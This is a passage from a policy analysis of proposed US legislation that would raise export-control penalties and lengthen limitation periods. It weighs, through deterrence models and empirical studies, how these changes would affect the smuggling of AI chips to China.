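Self then tried to add the higher fines to the House defence bill, and Ryan Mackenzie, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried to add the ten-year limit. Both attempts seem to have failed at the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the full House may vote on. The committee's July list includes two other amendments from Self, but neither the fines nor Mackenzie's time limit.

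The higher fines are also missing from the three chip measures that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the final defence bill. Negotiators had not published the final text by 5 December, so they could still add the fines. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged Congress in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to pass a defence bill that does no harm to the AI chip industry. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

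### What the new maximum would change

The maximum fine would double for a sale worth more than $300,000. It would more than triple for a sale worth less than about $187,000, because the fixed sum would apply. The largest proportional increase would therefore fall on the smallest sales, which rarely involve AI servers.

The fines BIS actually imposes might change less. Its guidelines tie the starting figure to the legal maximum only in egregious cases, as the table in Covington's *US Commerce Department Continues Revising Export Controls Enforcement and Voluntary Disclosure Policies* (2024) makes clear. For an illegal sale of $100 million worth of servers, the highest starting figures would be:

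| Type of case | Now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, company reported itself | $50 million | $50 million |
| Ordinary, company did not | $100 million | $100 million |
| Egregious, company reported itself | $100 million | $200 million |
| Egregious, company did not | $200 million | $400 million |

Bosch paid half the value of its sales, and BIS could have started from the same figure under the bill. But BIS fined Applied Materials $252.5 million, the most the law allowed, and the bill would have raised that maximum to $505 million. Cadence also paid at or near the maximum. The Applied Materials and Cadence cases are the best evidence that the current limit keeps BIS from imposing larger fines, though neither involved AI chips.

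### The comparison with arms exports

Peters's figure of about $1.2 million for arms exports leaves out part of the rule. *Adjusted Civil Penalties for 2025*, a notice from the logistics company Mohawk Global, gives the maximum as $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For any sale worth more than about $636,000, the two laws allow the same maximum fine, twice the sale's value.

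The comparison therefore supports raising the fixed sum but not the multiple, which is the part that would affect AI chips. Under the bill, BIS could fine a company $40 million for illegally exporting $10 million of AI servers, while the maximum for $10 million of missile parts would remain $20 million.

A higher multiple has some precedent. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) lists a maximum of five times the payment for certain prohibited payments under the arms rules. The same table gives $377,700 for violations of most sanctions, almost the same as BIS's fixed sum, but Peters chose the arms rules, which have the higher figure.

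### Ten years instead of five

The proposal for a longer time limit on bringing cases has had less attention, but it could help BIS sooner. Mackenzie's amendment would give BIS ten years from a violation to start a civil case, which it could do by sending the company a charging letter. Prosecutors would also have ten years to obtain an indictment. H.R. 8202, the separate bill for the same purpose, dates from 6 April 2026 and was still waiting for a House vote in May, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 8202*.

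Unlike the bill on fines, Mackenzie's text has no clause limiting it to future violations. The Supreme Court held in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that legislators cannot revive a criminal case whose time limit has expired, but courts have generally accepted extensions for cases that are still open. When Congress gave the Treasury ten years for sanctions cases in 2024, the Treasury also applied the extension only to cases still open. If Congress passed Mackenzie's text before October 2027 and courts read it the same way, BIS would not lose any AI chip case to the time limit until October 2032.

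However, the EAR require exporters to keep records for only five years, so in an old case a company could lawfully have destroyed the invoices by the time agents asked for them. BIS would need to lengthen that period as well, which it can do by changing its own rules.

A later deadline may also delay fines. BIS has tended to settle cases just before the current deadline, so investigators given ten years may take all ten.

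### A simple model of deterrence

The usual way to estimate the effect of a higher fine comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker treated offenders as people who weigh what they expect to gain against what they expect to lose. Applied to an illegal chip sale, the calculation needs three numbers:

- *m*, the seller's profit as a share of the sale's value
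- *k*, the fine as a multiple of that value
- *p*, the chance that BIS imposes the fine

A seller with a profit margin of *m* gains *mV* on a sale worth *V*. If the fine is *k* times the value of the sale and the chance of being fined is *p*, the seller expects to lose *pkV*. The sale stops being worthwhile when *p* exceeds *m*/*k*. At a 50 per cent margin, that threshold is 25 per cent if the fine is twice the value of the sale and 12.5 per cent if it is four times.

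| Seller's margin | Fine equal to the value | Twice the value | Four times the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published reliable figures for smugglers' margins or their chance of being fined. Smuggled chips have sold in China for roughly 50 to 100 per cent above the manufacturer's price, but everyone in the chain has to share that mark-up and pay expenses out of it. The 10 per cent row better fits a server maker or distributor that sells at normal prices without questioning its buyers.

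Some of the model's omissions make deterrence look too easy. It assumes that a company will pay the maximum fine, but BIS usually settles for less. It also ignores delay. If a company discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, a fine of twice the value, paid after five years, is equivalent to 1.2 times the value today. A fine of four times the value, paid after ten years, is equivalent to 1.5 times. Most of the benefit of doubling the fine would disappear if BIS used all the extra time it is asking for.

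Other omitted factors could strengthen deterrence. A seller may fear prison, the loss of its export privileges or Nvidia's refusal to supply it, any of which could be worse than a fine. Repeated sales also increase the risk of exposure. If each shipment has a 3 per cent chance of exposing the seller, the chance that at least one of ten shipments does so is about 26 per cent, just over the 25 per cent threshold in the table. This comparison holds only if BIS can still fine the company for all ten, which a longer time limit would make more likely.

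The margin isn't fixed either. If the chance of a fine is 10 per cent, raising the multiple from two to four raises the expected fine from 20 to 40 per cent of the value, or by $4,000 on a $20,000 chip. Some smugglers would give up, and the rest would try to charge $4,000 more. How far the trade shrank would depend on how many Chinese buyers refused to pay the higher price. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that banned Nvidia chips had doubled in price on China's black market, according to the reading list in Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026). Tougher enforcement or stronger demand could explain such a rise, and in both cases smugglers who still have chips to sell now make more on each one.

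### Certainty and severity

In Becker's basic model, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of imposing it. Doubling the fine is also far cheaper, because Congress only has to change a number, whereas catching twice as many violators takes more agents and analysts and years of work.

Criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on actual offenders in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that the chance of being caught deters crime than that the severity of punishment does. Most of this research concerns street crime and prison sentences. A company with lawyers and a finance department may be closer to Becker's calculating offender than a burglar is, so the finding is only suggestive for export controls.

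Fewer studies have examined companies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a 2014 review by Sally Simpson and colleagues, found little evidence that punishment alone reduces corporate offending. Combined measures, such as inspections backed by penalties and education, had a clearer effect.

Fines can still deter well when companies see others being fined. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). They found that one additional fine cut the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, largely because other mills took notice. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. This suggests that BIS might deter more smuggling by fining one large supplier of smuggled AI chips under the present law than by obtaining a higher maximum and not using it.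 But paper mills have to report their own discharges regularly, so the regulator already knew about most violations, whereas BIS has to find violations before it can fine anyone.

Its leaders say it lacks the people to do so. Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle (Torres, 2026, *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era*). The administration wants to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million in fiscal 2027 and add 370 positions. If the chance of a fine rose in proportion to the budget, for example from 5 per cent to about 12 per cent, that would deter smugglers more than doubling the maximum fine would. The real gain would probably be smaller, since new agents need training and the remaining cases may be harder.

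More officers abroad would help too. Kessler said in June 2025 that BIS would like 30 export control officers instead of 11, according to an amendment from Kamlager-Dove published by the House Rules Committee (2026). Congress could pay for more staff and raise the maximum fine at the same time, but raising the maximum costs nothing, which may be why no one voted against it.

### Fines as a cost of doing business

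Officials argue that the old fines were too small to change anyone's behaviour. Kessler told the committee that too many companies had "viewed export controls as a cost of doing business", as Torres reported. Congressman Keith Self's office quoted him as wanting violators to pay "a price that actually hurts".

An experiment at Israeli day-care centres gives this argument some support. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when centres began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for a service. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A company that sets aside money for export fines may come to see them the same way.

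The very large fine on Applied Materials was twice the value of the goods it sold illegally, so the company lost far more on those sales than it can have earned from them. A manager who had known that BIS would catch the company would not have approved the sales. The fine was only about 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue, and doubling it would have raised that to about 2 per cent, but the comparison is a little unfair. The fine looked affordable mainly because the company was large and the illegal sales were a small part of its business.

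Kessler also said that all this had "changed dramatically" under the present administration. If he is right, companies are already responding to fines under the existing maximum, which weakens the case for raising it. His evidence was the rise in penalties between 2024 and 2025, which measures what BIS did but not whether companies are making fewer illegal sales.

### Companies that can pay and companies that cannot

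Raising the maximum fine, by whatever multiple, will not deter a company with almost no assets. Suppose a front company has $100,000 in the bank and passes on $20 million worth of servers. The legal maximum is $40 million now and would be $80 million under the bill, but in either case BIS could collect at most $100,000, or 0.5 per cent of the servers' value. If the company is in Malaysia or Hong Kong, BIS may not collect even that, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penal fines. The company's owners have more reason to fear prison, or losing the servers before the buyer pays.

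The bill is most likely to deter solvent companies that supply front companies. A distributor with a 10 per cent margin would give up $2 million in profit by refusing a suspicious order for the same $20 million worth of servers. If it thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of a maximum fine, its expected loss from accepting the order is $1.2 million under the present law and $2.4 million under the bill, so it would accept now but refuse if the bill passed. Smugglers need such suppliers, so a higher maximum fine could make it harder for a shell company to buy servers, even though the fine can't hurt the shell company itself.

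For that to work, distributors have to believe in the 3 per cent, but so far BIS seems to have fined nobody over smuggled AI chips. They also have to expect BIS to call their case egregious, because otherwise the higher maximum would not affect the starting figure for the fine. BIS could help by announcing that it will normally call a case egregious if the seller ignored obvious red flags on a large order of AI chips.

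Even when a company can pay its fine, the fine may not punish the people responsible. Shareholders pay it, while a salesman may already have collected the commission. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say insiders deceived the company's compliance staff. A higher corporate fine would give the company more reason to watch such people, but the insiders would have more to fear from a criminal charge.

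### Whether companies would still report themselves

Peters himself warned that higher penalties might discourage voluntary self-disclosure. Reporting a violation halves the starting figure for the fine, both now and under the bill, so a company that compares only the fines with and without disclosure will report when it thinks BIS has more than a 50 per cent chance of finding out anyway. Doubling both fines does not change that threshold, which makes the risk less worrying than it first appears.

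The warning is more convincing for companies that a fine could bankrupt. A company worth $150 million might discover an egregious illegal sale of $100 million. Today, it could report the sale, pay up to $100 million and stay in business. Under the bill, the reduced fine could be $200 million, so reporting the sale might ruin the company just as getting caught would, and its directors might prefer to stay silent and hope nobody finds out.

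When BIS revised its guidelines in 2024, it removed the percentage reductions it had generally given for certain mitigating factors, according to Covington. This makes it harder for a company's lawyers to predict the size of its fine.

BIS could fix most of this without Congress. For example, it could keep the starting figure for self-reported egregious cases at the value of the sale, which would be a quarter of the new maximum. A company would then have reason to report if it saw more than a 25 per cent chance of discovery. The whistleblower bill would also push companies towards reporting, because employees who stand to receive part of the fine make discovery more likely. The Justice Department's presumption against prosecuting companies that come forward is valuable to them whatever fine BIS imposes.

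### The burden on exporters

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) complained about rising fines and slower training in September and returned to the subject in November. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) proposes steps to keep compliance manageable.

The lack of training is a serious objection to the bill because a fine deters only people who know they are about to break a rule. For Coastal, the brush maker, the bill would have raised the maximum fine from $6.7 million to $21.6 million, or 54 times the value of the goods. A company like that might read about the fine and hire a compliance officer. It might just as easily never hear about the fine, or respond by refusing lawful orders from anywhere in Asia.

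BIS probably would not fine such a company the full amount, since it sends far more warning letters than fines. Still, small exporters have to trust its restraint, and the bill does not distinguish an honest mistake over a cheap part from a deliberate sale of servers. Congress could have raised only the multiple, which would have doubled the maximum for large sales of AI chips without changing the fixed sum for small sales.

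On the day it approved the higher fines, the committee also approved a bill to help companies comply, though five members opposed that bill. Simpson's review suggests that higher fines would work better combined with such help than alone. But training costs money and would do nothing about smugglers who already understand the rules.

### Legal sales and smuggled chips

The administration has been asking for tougher penalties while licensing sales of some of the chip models that smugglers were caught moving. Critics of the H200 policy argue that the licences undercut the push for tougher penalties, because a distributor may struggle to see an unlicensed H200 sale as a serious offence when ByteDance can buy the same chip with a licence.

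Prosecutors can reasonably answer that a licensed H200 comes with conditions on who may use it and how many the exporter may sell, while a smuggled one is sold without them. The critics' argument is weak for Blackwell chips in any case.

Supporters of legal sales reply that such sales take customers away from smugglers. In Becker's model, if legal competition cut the mark-up on a smuggled H200 from 50 to 20 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of the present maximum fine would be enough to deter the seller, down from 25 per cent. That is a slightly larger effect than doubling the fine would have. The lower mark-up would also affect shell companies, since they too need a profit.

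So far the legal supply has probably been too small to do this. On Grunewald's estimate, the licensed H200s that had entered mainland China by November 2026 equal about 6 per cent of the smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate. Companies that want Blackwell chips may also keep paying smugglers for them, no matter how many H200s they can buy legally.

The black-market price rise in June does not show whether legal sales draw buyers away from smugglers, because hardly any licensed H200s had reached China by then. If they do, the price of a smuggled H200 should fall relative to that of a smuggled B200 as legal deliveries grow.
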